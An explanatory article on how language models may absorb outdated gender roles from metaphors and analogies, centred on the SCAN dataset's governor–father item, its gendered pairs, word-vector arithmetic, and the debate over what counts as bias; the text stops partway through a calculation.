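# Gender and other social biases in the metaphors and analogies that language models learn from

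## Background: analogies, metaphors and word vectors

*Scientific and Creative Analogies in Pretrained Language Models* (Czinczoll, Yannakoudakis and colleagues, 2022) introduced SCAN, a collection of scientific and metaphorical analogies for testing language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. One item is government:household :: governor:father, or "government is to household as governor is to father". The analogy works only for a reader who takes the father to be the head of the household, so a statement about government also conveys an old division of authority between the sexes. A language model that learns from such statements, or from the mass of writing behind them, may learn to link authority with men, and a test that counts "father" as the right answer rewards that link.

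Analogies and metaphors both describe one subject through another, and both are common in ordinary language. Bowdle and Gentner, in *The Career of Metaphor*, cite an analysis of television programs in which speakers used about one unique metaphor for every 25 words. A model that learns from human writing therefore learns from many metaphors. Czinczoll and colleagues listed the gender roles in their data as a limitation and called for more research on how neural models encode them. Few researchers have since studied metaphor and gender bias in models together, so much of the relevant evidence comes from related work on words, occupations and analogies.

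### Proportional analogies and structure-mapping

A proportional analogy is a statement of the form "A is to B as C is to D", written A:B::C:D. A simple arithmetic example is 3:6::2:4, where the second number in each pair is twice the first. Only that relation matters. The psychologist Dedre Gentner illustrated this with 3:6::200:400, which is just as good an analogy even though 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

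Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) note in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* that the two middle terms of a proportional analogy can change places. The SCAN item government:household :: governor:father pairs words across subjects. Swapping its middle terms gives government:governor :: household:father, which makes the relation easier to see. A governor heads a government as a father heads a household.

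Most interesting analogies involve more than four terms. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, set out the best-known theory of how people interpret them. An analogy connects a source domain, the familiar subject (which Gentner calls the "base"), to a target domain, the subject that needs explaining. People think of each domain as a set of objects that have attributes, such as the sun being yellow, and relations to each other, such as a planet revolving around the sun.

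In the comparison of the atom to the solar system, a reader first pairs the objects, matching the sun to the nucleus and a planet to an electron. The reader then discards the sun's attributes, such as being yellow and hot, but keeps the relations between the objects. The nucleus attracts the electron and is more massive than it, and the electron revolves around the nucleus. The full list of matched elements is called the mapping.

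The analogy between the solar system and the atom also leaves out some relations. The sun is hotter than the planets, yet no one infers that a nucleus is hotter than its electrons. Gentner explains this with the systematicity principle, that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. Attraction, mass, distance and revolution constrain one another. If the attraction between sun and planet weakened, the distance would grow, and if the planet were the heavier body, the sun would revolve around it. Temperature is not part of that system. An earlier paper, *Are Scientific Analogies Metaphors?* (Gentner, 1981), showed the same thing with equations. The law of gravitation, F = Gmm′/r², becomes the law for the force between two charges, F = −qq′/r², when charge replaces mass and the constant changes.

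People also use analogies to guess at what they do not yet know about the target. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993), in *The shift from metaphor to analogy in Western science*, give the example of the French physicist Sadi Carnot, who compared a heat engine to a waterfall in 1824. The power of a waterfall is proportional to the height of the drop. The analogy led Carnot to ask whether the power of a heat engine is likewise proportional to the difference in temperature, but it could not answer the question, which he left open for investigation.

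The experimental support is reasonably good. Gentner and Jeziorski review studies in which adults explaining an analogy tended to mention relations and leave out attributes, and judged analogies sounder when the relations formed a connected system. More recently, Gentner (2025) reported in *Analogy* general agreement that people align relations of the same kind and match objects by their roles. Gentner is assessing her own theory there, though Petersen and colleagues also take mapping between systems to be the core of analogical reasoning.

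By these rules, the father's sex in the SCAN item is an attribute and should drop out, while the relation of authority carries over. The theory doesn't support the conclusion that a governor must be a man. The gendered assumption is already in the description of the source domain, where the head of the household is a father rather than a parent. This is a deduction from the theory, and readers or language models may not interpret the item this way.

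### Conceptual metaphors

Gentner's examples are mostly deliberate comparisons, but Lakoff and Johnson, a linguist and a philosopher, were interested in comparisons that people make without noticing. In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), they argued that much of everyday thought relies on conceptual metaphors, which are habitual ways of understanding one subject through another. Their opening example is argument as war. English speakers call a claim indefensible, attack the weak points of an argument, shoot an argument down, and win or lose arguments. Lakoff and Johnson hold that the metaphor also shapes how people argue, since they treat each other as opponents and plan strategies. They ask the reader to imagine a culture that sees argument as a dance, with performers who aim for balance, and they doubt that an outsider would recognise the activity as arguing.

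A conceptual metaphor maps one domain onto another, as a scientific analogy does. For argument as war, SCAN matches "combatant" with "debater", "battleground" with "topic", "position" with "claim", "attack" with "criticize", and "maneuver" with "rhetoric". Government as household is the same kind of comparison.

Such metaphors can depend on particular social arrangements. Lakoff and Johnson trace "time is money" to modern industrial societies, where employers pay by the hour, week or year, and point out that some cultures have no such idea. A metaphor with a household as its source domain presumably depends on how its users organise their households.

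According to the entry on metaphor in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, critics have objected that Lakoff and Johnson's theory relies too heavily on linguistic evidence for claims about the mind, and that it leaves the mental process vague. These objections matter less for language models than for psychology, because models learn from text, and the regular patterns that Lakoff and Johnson found in text exist whether or not they reveal how people think.

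### How a scientific analogy differs from a conventional metaphor

Analogies and metaphors differ most clearly in how openly people make the comparison. A scientist who calls DNA a recipe is offering an explanation, and colleagues can ask which parts correspond and where the comparison fails. Someone who speaks of falling in love is using a stock phrase. Lakoff and Johnson say that speakers are hardly ever conscious of the metaphor of argument as war.

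Scientific analogies are also held to a stricter standard of clarity, which requires each element of the source to correspond to one definite element of the target. In the 1981 paper, Gentner asked 20 people to rate 20 scientific and 20 literary comparisons. The experimenters considered half of each kind good and half poor. The good scientific analogies scored higher than the poor ones on clarity and lower on richness, which is roughly the number of things that carry over. Good literary metaphors scored higher than poor ones on richness and about the same on clarity. The experiment was small, and lines from poets differ from everyday stock phrases, so it supports the claim about science better than any claim about conventional metaphor.

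Bowdle and Gentner propose that people understand a new metaphor by comparing its two subjects, but that as repeated use makes the metaphor conventional, they switch to treating the target as a member of a category. "Science is a glacier" requires a comparison, because "glacier" has no settled second meaning. "My job is a jail" takes less work for anyone who already uses "jail" for any unpleasant, confining situation. If that is right, readers of a conventional metaphor have little reason to think about its source domain, and could easily miss an outdated assumption in it.

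The boundary between analogy and metaphor is blurred. Gentner and Jeziorski treat analogy as a special case of metaphor and accept that Lakoff and Johnson's conceptual metaphors could also qualify as analogies. For example, Czinczoll and colleagues could write out the comparison of government to a household as a list of correspondences, but in ordinary prose it appears in scattered phrases that nobody states as an analogy.

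### Word vectors

Computers need words in numerical form to work with these patterns. A word vector, or embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a set of word vectors with 300 numbers for each of 3 million English words and terms. A program called word2vec computed these vectors from Google News articles.

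Nobody writes these numbers by hand. The program goes through the text with a window of a few words and adjusts the vectors according to which words occur near each other. One way to express what it picks up is pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)=\log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

Here P(i,j) is the probability that words i and j occur together within the window, and P(i) and P(j) are the probabilities of each word alone. The value is zero when two words occur together exactly as often as they would by chance, and positive when they occur together more often. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors.

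The standard measure of that similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by their lengths, so only their directions affect the cosine. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1 because they point the same way, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and have a cosine of 0. The lecture notes *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (2026) give "grape" and "raisin", with a cosine of about 0.95, as an example of two very similar words. A high cosine shows that two words occur in similar contexts, but not why they do.

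Differences between vectors carry information too. Take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", and the result lands near "queen". Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain this with a simplified model in which every word is a bundle of yes-or-no attributes. With two attributes, and +1 for yes and −1 for no, the arithmetic looks like this:

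| | Royal | Feminine |
|---|---|---|
| king | +1 | −1 |
| man | −1 | −1 |
| woman | −1 | +1 |
| king − man + woman | +1 | +1 |

The last row is the description of "queen". To get from attributes to real vectors, Korchinski and colleagues assume that each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently of the others. Being royal makes "throne" more likely nearby by some factor, and being feminine makes "her" more likely by another. Independent factors multiply, and the logarithm in the PMI formula turns the multiplication into addition, so vectors built from PMI add and subtract as the attributes do. The result is exact in the simplified model, but in real text the attributes interfere with one another and the counts are noisy, so the sum only comes close to "queen".

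Their account also explains why the king–queen pattern persists when researchers remove from the text the word pairs that exemplify it, such as man–woman and king–queen. Each word still appears near other words, and those are enough to determine its position. By the same reasoning, deleting every sentence that compares a governor to a father would probably not remove a link between governing and men if thousands of other sentences support it.

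Vector arithmetic also captures differences that come from social custom rather than from the definitions of words. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "man" minus "woman" is close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". Their method relies on a gender direction, the line in the vector space along which pairs such as "he" and "she" differ most consistently.

### Language models and the places where an analogy can sit

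Current language models also represent words as vectors, but the vectors change with context. Word2vec has a single vector for "governor", whether the word means the head of a state or a device that limits the speed of an engine. A language model computes a new vector each time the word occurs, using the words around it. Czinczoll and colleagues note that this makes the king–queen arithmetic hard to apply to such models, and they had the models complete sentences instead. Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict words across a very large body of text. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, predicts the next word, and Google's BERT predicts a hidden one. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often to make it follow instructions or do a particular job.

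An analogy's effect on a model therefore depends on where it appears. It can occur in the pretraining text, usually as scattered phrases among billions of others. Developers can include it in a curated fine-tuning set, where a few thousand examples may markedly change the model's behaviour. Researchers can also use it in a test set, which measures the model without changing it.

The SCAN experiments involved all of these. Czinczoll and colleagues fine-tuned models that others had pretrained, using 70 percent of an older collection of word analogies called BATS, then tested them on held-out BATS items and on SCAN. The governor–father item was used only for testing, so the models could not have learned from it in that experiment, though it did help define which answers counted as correct.

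However, test items can leak into training data. Czinczoll and colleagues published SCAN openly, so later developers may have included it in the web text they used for pretraining. Gentner's 2025 article describes a dispute over this issue with GPT-3, a model from 2020. One study found that GPT-3 did well on analogy problems, but another found that GPT-3 and its successor GPT-4 did substantially worse than people on problems that were absent from the training data. Both models are now old, so the result doesn't show what current models can do, but it is still difficult to tell a learned pattern from a memorized answer.

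### Association, stereotype and outdated gender role

An association is a model's measurable tendency to link a word or role with a social group. Many associations are harmless. Bolukbasi and colleagues expect "brother" to be closer to "man" than to "woman", since a brother is male by definition. They see a problem when a word that is neutral by definition, such as "receptionist", is closer to one of the two than to the other.

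A stereotype is a widely shared belief about what members of a social group are like or do. Since people hold these beliefs, researchers have to ask people about them. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked US crowd workers to judge the analogies that their word vectors produced, and the workers recognised many as common gender stereotypes.

An outdated gender role, which Czinczoll and colleagues call "antiquated", is a division of tasks or authority by sex that is assumed in a text but is no longer the accepted norm. In the SCAN item, the outdated role is the father's position as head of the household. The belief that men are natural leaders would be a stereotype, and a model's tendency to continue a sentence about a governor with "he" would be an association. Readers can identify the role from the item, but the association has to be measured in a particular model.

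## The SCAN dataset and its outdated gender roles

Czinczoll and colleagues built the Scientific and Creative Analogy dataset (SCAN) because existing test sets mostly compared things that were already alike. A typical item in those sets is entertain:entertainer::examine:examiner. Petersen and van der Plas (2023), in *Can Language Models Learn Analogical Reasoning?*, call such analogies trivially easy. SCAN compares distant subjects, such as a slot machine and the mutation of bacteria, and matches several elements of each.

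The dataset has 449 analogies in 65 mappings. Twenty of the mappings come from a list that the computer scientist Peter Turney compiled in 2008. Czinczoll and colleagues added 43 metaphorical mappings and 2 scientific ones, drawing on the Master Metaphor List, a catalogue of conceptual metaphors from Lakoff's research group, and on other work in linguistics. Three metaphor experts matched the elements of one domain to those of the other. The matches therefore record how a few specialists understood each metaphor, but not how often English speakers use it.

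### One mapping in full

The governor–father item belongs to a mapping with the household as its source domain and government as its target domain. The whole mapping is short:

| Household (source) | Government (target) |
|---|---|
| household | government |
| house | parliament |
| father | president |
| servant | politician |
| father | governor |
| father | mayor |
| housekeeper | secretary |

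The first row names the two domains, and each of the other six rows forms one analogy with it. The fifth row gives household:government::father:governor, which is the published example with the terms in each pair reversed.

A country has a president, governors and mayors, but this household has only one person in charge, so "father" appears three times. The mapping has no mother but includes a servant and a housekeeper, which makes the household old-fashioned in its class arrangements as well as its gender roles.

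### What the authors wrote about gender

Czinczoll and colleagues listed outdated gender roles among the limitations of their data, giving the governor and the father as their example. They called for research on how models encode these roles, but added that such relations often still matter for understanding the metaphors.

That remark is easy to defend, because a model that had not learned the convention that the father heads the household would misinterpret a lot of older political writing. Learning a convention is different from endorsing it, but whether an item like this one counts as biased is a separate question.

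The experiments recorded how highly a model ranked the expected word, averaged over many analogies, and did not measure gender bias. Even a perfect result on the governor–father item would show only that the model can complete the metaphor. To find out whether it also links governors with men, a researcher would have to test it on sentences that mention no household and compare its answers for men and women.

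### Counting the gendered items

The limitations section gives one example of outdated gender roles but no total. The data are public, though, and are easy to count in a reformatted copy on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. The copy, *scientific and creative analogy*, has 45 rows instead of 65 mappings, apparently because whoever prepared it merged mappings with the same target domain. It contains 451 matched pairs, not counting the names of the domains, two more than the published total of 449.

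Twelve of the 451 pairs contain a word that is male or female by definition or by its form:

| Row in the copy | Pairs with a gendered word |
|---|---|
| household → government | father → president, father → governor, father → mayor |
| family → state | father → president, father → governor |
| ship → nation | father → law |
| courtship → politics | suitor → incumbent, suitor → politician, woman → public |
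| hunt → business | hunter → businessman |
| weapon → money | fighter → businessman |
| war → sport | soldier → sportsman |

The twelve pairs make up less than 3 percent of the data, and all of them are in metaphorical mappings. Eleven have a male word, and six of those have "father". The only female word in the dataset is "woman", which stands for the public that politicians court. The word "mother" never appears, even in the row about the family and the state.

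That row also matches the neutral word "parent" with "government". So whoever wrote the mapping had a neutral word available and used it for the institution, but used "father" for the president and the governor. This may have been an oversight, or an attempt to record how people actually use the metaphor.

Of the twelve pairs, those with "father" and those about courtship depend on outdated gender roles, since they make sense only if fathers give orders and men do the courting. "Businessman" and "sportsman" are just masculine job titles, and a dataset compiler could replace them with "businessperson" and "athlete" without changing the metaphor. Replacing "father" is harder because the metaphor depends on the father's position in the household.

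Another reader might count differently, and twelve is best taken as a minimum, because a search for gendered words can't find every assumption about gender. The copy also matches a herder with the pope, an office that only men have held, but this count excludes the pair because "pope" is a title rather than a word for a man. The pair housekeeper → secretary contains no gendered word either, yet many readers will picture women in both jobs.

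Some other pairs are socially loaded without involving gender. One row matches a beast with a criminal and a cage with a jail, and later matches a virus with a criminal. No item names a race or a nationality.

### Where the gendered items came from

The gendered items were not in Turney's original list, which survives as a small text file. *Systematic Analogies* (Turney, 2008) contains ten scientific analogies adapted from *Mental Leaps*, by the psychologist Keith Holyoak and the philosopher Paul Thagard, and ten metaphors adapted from Lakoff and Johnson's *Metaphors We Live By*. None of the twenty contains a word for a family member or any other gendered word. The people in them appear as debaters, buyers, travellers, leaders and followers.

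All twelve gendered pairs therefore came from the 2022 additions. The comparison of argument to war shows how these additions extend Turney's original list. Under the domain names, Turney listed six matches, including soldier → debater and weapon → logic. The Hugging Face copy keeps these six and then adds eight, including combatant → debater and retreat → retraction.

The change of subject probably explains most of the difference. Turney's metaphors are about arguments, beliefs, theories, time, ideas and the mind, few of which need to be described in terms of people. The additions cover government, the nation, politics, business and sport, where some people have authority over others. A compiler who wants to compare a president to the head of a household has to say who that head is. The choice of "father" could have come from either the linguistic sources or the three experts.

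This is modest evidence that outdated roles can get into such data without anyone holding a view about women. The compilers set out to record conventional metaphors for social institutions, and those conventions are older than present norms.

### From test set to training data

SCAN began as a test, but Petersen and van der Plas used it as training data to find out whether a model could learn to reason by analogy. They fine-tuned BERT on four collections of analogies, and SCAN was by far the largest.

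To get more examples out of SCAN, they combined the matched pairs within each mapping. A mapping with n matched pairs yields

$$\binom{n}{2}=\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

proportional analogies, because any two pairs make one. From father → president and servant → politician, for instance, comes father:servant::president:politician.

The household mapping has seven pairs, counting the names of the domains, and any two pairs form an analogy, so it yields 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 analogies. "Father" fills three of the seven places and appears in 15 of the 21, all except the 6 formed from the four pairs without it. If it filled only one place, it would appear in 6. Three of the 15 compare the father with himself, as in father:father::president:governor. Without the names of the domains, the mapping has six pairs and yields 15 analogies, 12 of which contain "father".

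The expansion thus makes a few gendered items more prominent within their own mapping, where well over two-thirds of the examples now mention a father, but these items are still rare in the training set as a whole. Petersen and van der Plas made one false analogy for every true one by shuffling the second pair, which gave them 3,102 items from SCAN, about 63 percent of their data. Around 1,550 of those items were true analogies, and the household mapping accounts for roughly 1 percent of these.

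What might a model learn from these examples? In the most successful version of the experiment, the training adjusted BERT's vectors so as to increase

$$\cos(a-b,\;c-d)$$

for true analogies a:b::c:d, and to reduce it for false ones. In other words, the difference between the first two vectors should point the same way as the difference between the last two. Take father:housekeeper::governor:secretary, which the household mapping also yields. If the vectors for "father" and "housekeeper" differ partly along a gender direction, one way to satisfy the objective is to make "governor" and "secretary" differ along it too. Another is to take the gender out of the first difference. The objective rewards both equally, and Petersen and van der Plas did not look at which of them occurred. They did repeat the warning about antiquated gender roles, which they thought "could be potentially harmful",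 but they don't describe removing the items.

Before training, BERT was right about 52 percent of the time when labeling SCAN analogies as true or false, which is close to guessing. After training, it was right 82 percent of the time on SCAN analogies it had not seen. Petersen and van der Plas point out that the words in those analogies had often occurred in other training examples, so familiarity may account for some of the gain. On a separate test written for people, BERT's accuracy rose from 53 to 69 percent, compared with about 84 percent for American college students. A few thousand examples were therefore enough to change how BERT handled relations between words. The training might reasonably be expected to affect gender associations too, but only a tiny share of the examples were gendered, so the effect could have been too small to notice.

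In the Hugging Face copy, the row for ship → nation contains a captain, a crew and a storm, but also a father, children, disobedience and punishment, which clearly belong to the separate metaphor of the nation as a family. If a developer expanded this merged row in the same way to train a model, its 12 pairs would give 66 analogies, 11 of them containing "father". One would be captain:father::president:law, which no metaphor expert ever approved.

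A warning would naturally go in the data card, the page that describes a dataset to its users. The card for this copy, written under the account name relbert, describes the task, which is to reorder a shuffled list of target terms to match the source terms. It also gives the language and licence and links to the paper. It does not mention bias or gender, so a developer who relies on the card alone will not learn about the problem that the dataset's authors pointed out.

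The card's task also fits the household row badly because it assumes that every source term has exactly one partner. The row has three identical fathers, and the data doesn't determine which should go with the president and which with the mayor, so a model that swapped the two would lose marks for an equally good answer.

### How well models do on SCAN

The models of 2022 did badly. Czinczoll and colleagues had each model produce a ranked list of words to complete an analogy, and scored the lists by mean reciprocal rank:

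$$\mathrm{MRR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here N is the number of analogies and r is the position of the expected word in the list. A model that always puts the expected word first scores 1, and one that always puts it tenth scores 0.1. On the metaphorical analogies, GPT-2 scored .054, BERT .034 and GloVe, an older type of word vector model, .006. GPT-2's score is equivalent to always ranking the expected word eighteenth or nineteenth. The models did better on the scientific analogies. Fine-tuning on BATS made their results on SCAN worse, which Czinczoll and colleagues attribute to the difference between the kinds of analogy in the two datasets.

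These averages don't show how a model handled the governor and the father. A low score also isn't evidence that a model is unbiased. A model may fail to complete an analogy about a household and still prefer "he" for a governor in an ordinary sentence, since the two tasks require different abilities.

Scores on SCAN from later models are scarce. *RelBERT* (2023) describes a language model fine-tuned to recognise when two pairs of words have the same relation. Its best version correctly answered 27.2 percent of multiple-choice questions made from SCAN. This accuracy can't be compared with the 2022 scores, which are reciprocal ranks. In the same comparison, fastText, another set of older word vectors, beat language models without this fine-tuning.

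There seems to be no published SCAN score for any model released in 2025 or 2026, although Petersen and colleagues' May 2026 survey still lists the dataset among the main collections of semantic analogies.

Results on other analogy tests leave little doubt that the 2022 scores are out of date. In *How Are Metaphors Processed by Language Models?*, Boisson, Ushio and colleagues (2024) used 374 multiple-choice questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and sorted most of them into metaphorical and other analogies. In one question, the pair that matches weave:fabric is write:text. Each question has five options, so guessing would score 20 percent. GPT-3.5 got 32.6 percent of the metaphorical questions right. Its successor, GPT-4, got 75.0 percent, slightly more than its 72.6 percent on the other analogies.

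More recently, *Parallelograms Strike Back* (2026) compared the words people and language models chose to complete analogies, and found that judges reliably preferred the models' choices. None of these analogies came from SCAN, but a current model would very probably complete far more of SCAN's metaphors than GPT-2 did, including the one about the governor. If so, the question Czinczoll and colleagues raised about how models encode such roles matters more now than it did when models could hardly solve the analogies.

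### Later collections of metaphors

Researchers have built several other collections since 2022 but have paid little attention to social bias in them. For *MEAN*, a 2023 dataset, Pitarch, Bernad and Gracia turned 71 metaphors from MetaNet, a repository of almost 700 conceptual metaphors, into 166 analogies. Each has one right ending and three wrong ones, chosen so that a mistake shows whether the model confused the subject or the role. After fine-tuning, versions of BERT and the related model RoBERTa mostly picked the right ending 75 to 88 percent of the time. Pitarch and her colleagues observe that metaphors are sensitive devices that can change how people see the world, but they don't check their dataset for stereotypes.

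Boisson and colleagues considered SCAN for their 2024 experiments but decided against it because they needed false analogies as well as true ones, and SCAN has only true ones. They also noted that the original tests covered only small models. Gender roles played no part in the decision, and neither their limitations section nor their ethics section discusses social bias.

A year later, in *Automatic Extraction of Metaphoric Analogies from Literary Texts*, the same group (Boisson, Siddique and colleagues, 2025) collected 204 short texts that each contain a metaphorical analogy and asked language models to pick out its four terms. GPT-4 found all of the stated terms in 61 percent of cases. They suggest in their introduction that extracting analogies could help to identify indirect biases, citing Bolukbasi and colleagues' work on word vectors. They did not measure any bias, so this suggestion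 is still untested. They also warn in their ethics statement that some of the sentences may be offensive or harmful.

Boisson and colleagues' method could be useful here because it starts from sentences that people wrote, and they keep the text and usually the author. SCAN contains only the finished list of matches, so a reader can't find out who compared a governor to a father, or when. Their texts are also likely to contain outdated gender roles, since 60 of the 204 come from a collection of metaphors of mind that centres on the eighteenth century.

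But the way they score answers would need to change first. One of their texts is a remark by the Californian politician Jesse Unruh, "Money is the mother's milk of politics", which they analyse as money:politics::milk:baby. They treat "mother's" as an optional modifier, and for most of their results they compare only the main noun of each phrase. A model that answers "milk" gets full credit, and "mother's", the only gendered word in the sentence, doesn't affect the score.

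## When a metaphor is biased and when it records a convention

Two readers can agree on every gendered word in SCAN and still disagree about whether the dataset is biased, partly because they judge the items differently and partly because they mean different things by "biased". One objects to any item that puts a father in charge. The other replies that English speakers do compare rulers to fathers, and that a collection of metaphors should contain what people say.

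### Four ways a metaphor can involve a social group

| How the group comes in | Example |
|---|---|
| A gendered word fills a place in the mapping | A governor is like a father |
| The source domain takes a role for granted | A household has one head, who is a man |
| The metaphor gives a gender stereotype to things without gender | An egg cell waits while sperm cells compete |
| The metaphor describes the group itself | Migrants are a flood |

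Replacing a gendered word doesn't always remove the assumption behind it. If a compiler changed "father" to "head of the household", a reader who expects the head to be a man would still picture a man.

Shejole and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings*, reserve the word "stereotype" for beliefs about social groups. This excludes statements about animals and objects, and would also exclude descriptions of cells. The exclusion makes sense for their purpose because they wanted clean examples for training stereotype detectors. But a sentence that calls an egg cell passive can still depend on an unstated stereotype, because the writer may be drawing on a belief about women, and a reader may recognise it.

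A metaphor that describes the group itself is a claim about people. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) treats equating a group with children, animals, diseases or objects as a form of demeaning, because it represents the members as less than fully human. The closest example in SCAN is the pair beast → criminal, although criminals are defined by an act rather than by sex, race or origin.

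### The argument that the dataset is biased

Spelled out, the case against the governor–father item has four steps:

1. The item presupposes that men head households.
2. A test that includes the item rewards a model for reproducing that role.
3. The model carries the role into other uses, such as writing about real governors.
4. Carrying it over harms people.

Readers have to interpret the item to decide whether it presupposes a male head of household, though researchers could check the answer by surveying readers. One way to find a presupposition is to contradict it and see whether the comparison still makes sense. "A governor runs a government as a father runs a household in which the mother makes all the decisions" does not, so the comparison depends on the father's authority.

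Presupposing a role is still different from stating a stereotype. Davani, Pérez-Urbina and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations*, break a stereotype into five parts: the target group, the attribute, the association between them, the people who hold the belief, and the context, including the period. They point out that "French kings in the 1600s were white" is a fact, not a stereotype. By the same reasoning, "fathers had legal authority over their households in 1700" is a historical claim, while "fathers naturally run households" is a stereotype. The SCAN item fits both readings because it names no period and no one who holds the belief.

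The claim about reward follows from how the test is scored. Czinczoll and colleagues put each analogy into the sentence "If A is like B, then C is like D" and had the model supply the last word. A model that ranks "parent" first and "father" second scores 0.5 on the governor item instead of 1, unless the accepted answers also include "parent". But the incentive is tiny, since losing half a point on one of 449 items lowers the average by about 0.001. A score also has no effect on a model unless developers use it to choose between models or train on the items. Czinczoll and colleagues did neither in their SCAN experiments, but Petersen and van der Plas trained on SCAN.

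The argument depends on whether the role carries over, which is an empirical question. A model could learn that "father" answers a puzzle about households and never apply it elsewhere. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model with and without such items, then compare the two versions on sentences that mention no household. Petersen and van der Plas had a suitable model but did not make this comparison.

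The claim about harm is partly empirical and partly a matter of definition. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and sorted the harms they mentioned into two main kinds. Allocational harms occur when a system distributes jobs, credit or other resources unfairly. Representational harms occur when a system demeans a group, portrays it less favourably than others or fails to recognise that it exists. About a fifth of the papers gave allocational harm as a reason for the research, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Papers on word vectors were especially likely to cite unmeasured effects on systems built on those vectors as a reason for the research.

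Corvi and colleagues would require less evidence for some harms. In their account, text that reproduces a harmful social hierarchy entrenches it as soon as a system produces that text. The text may also affect readers' beliefs and feelings, then or later. On this view, researchers can find harm by examining outputs alone. They would still have to study people to find evidence of changed beliefs or lost opportunities, and Corvi and colleagues recommend studying human behaviour over time to assess how such systems affect public participation.

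If "biased" means that the data take an outdated role for granted, a critic needs only the first step of the argument, which SCAN concedes in its limitations statement. The critic needs all four steps if the word means that the data are likely to harm someone, and there is no direct evidence that the role carries over from SCAN.

### Knowing a convention and endorsing it

The first argument for the opposing case is that a model needs to know the convention to understand both older political writing and critics of the convention, who have to repeat the comparison to reject it.

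A model also needs this kind of knowledge to recognise bias. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, observe that linking women with shopping may seem harmful, but a model has to know the link to recognise the stereotype. One of their tests describes two men entering a lawyer's office, one with a new briefcase and the other in a wheelchair. Someone asks who was unable to understand the discussion, and the model has to say which answer would be the more harmful assumption. The expected answer is the man in the wheelchair, and a model that had never learned the prejudice about disabled people would have no reason to choose it.

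Philosophers make a related distinction between using a word and mentioning it. In an example from *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024), "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has 7 letters" mentions it. People who argue against hateful claims often have to quote them, and a filter that can't tell use from mention may treat the reply as hate speech. Similarly, a filter that deleted every comparison of a ruler to a father would also delete passages in which historians only report that comparison.

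Davani, Gubbi Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *GeniL*, applied a similar distinction to real text. They searched web pages in nine languages for sentences that contained both a group and an attribute people might associate with it, such as "French" and "rude". Trained annotators then judged whether each of more than 50,000 sentences generalised about a group, and if so whether it promoted the generalisation or only mentioned it. On average, only 5.9 percent of the sentences generalised, so counting how often the words occur together would greatly overestimate how much stereotyping a text contains. But the English results give critics some support, because 6.0 percent of sentences promoted a generalisation and only 1.6 percent mentioned one. This suggests that English writers who express a generalisation usually endorse it.

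The governor–father item contains no claim about all fathers, so it doesn't promote a generalisation. It also has no phrase such as "people used to think" to mark it as a report of someone else's view.

Text often fails to mirror reality, and *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) uses this point to answer a weaker defence, that a model simply learns what the world is like. People write about heads more often than kidneys, but kidneys are no rarer than heads. The frequency of a metaphor likewise shows what people chose to write, not who governs or who runs a household.

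For language models, asking where a pattern appears is more useful than asking whether the model endorses it, since it is unclear whether a model can endorse anything. Suppose two models both complete the SCAN item with "father", and a researcher then asks each to continue the sentence "The governor signed the bill and left for the airport." The first model avoids pronouns or varies them between attempts. The second writes "he" almost every time and describes the governor as a man when asked for a description.

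The two models have the same score on the SCAN item, but only the second treats an unnamed governor as a man by default. Shejole and Bhattacharyya would call the belief a stereotype and its use in judging a particular person a stereotypical bias. In their example, a resident assumes that a newcomer to the neighbourhood has some trait because of the newcomer's social group. In these terms, both models have learned the convention, but only the second applies it to a person when given nothing but the person's job.

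In real models, completing the metaphor and assuming that governors are men may not be separate. The same learned association could produce both "father" in the analogy and "he" in the sentence, and training that strengthened one might then strengthen the other. Researchers could test for both together. Wang and colleagues did something similar by pairing questions in which a model should distinguish between groups with questions in which it should treat them alike.

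### What a claim of bias has to specify

Blodgett and colleagues ask anyone who claims a system is biased to say which of its behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why. Many of the papers they surveyed did not do so. Sixteen percent gave only vague reasons for the research or none, and 32 percent had no apparent ethical motivation, often because they focused on system performance. According to Davani, Pérez-Urbina and colleagues, a 2021 assessment of stereotype benchmarks by Blodgett and others found similar problems. The benchmarks' definitions of "stereotype" often left out power relations and treated social categories inconsistently.

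"SCAN is biased" is too vague by this standard. A better claim would be that fine-tuning a certain model on SCAN makes it more likely to call an unnamed governor "he", which misrepresents women in public office. This specifies a group and a harm, and implies a comparison with the model before fine-tuning.

The choice of comparison can reverse a result. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, illustrate this with the stereotype that boys are good at maths. They measured how probable a version of the Llama model found each ending after "Boys" and after "Girls", using average log-probabilities, where a number closer to zero means a more probable ending:

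| Ending | After "Boys" | After "Girls" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| are good at math | −3.15 | −2.82 | −0.33 |
| are bad at math | −3.26 | −2.78 | −0.48 |

The first row alone suggests that the model links girls with being good at maths. The second suggests that it also links them with being bad at maths. Stepanova and colleagues found contradictions of this kind for 17 to 30 percent of the stereotypes they tested, depending on the model and language. Their solution is to subtract one difference from the other:

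$$B=(-0.33)-(-0.48)=0.15$$

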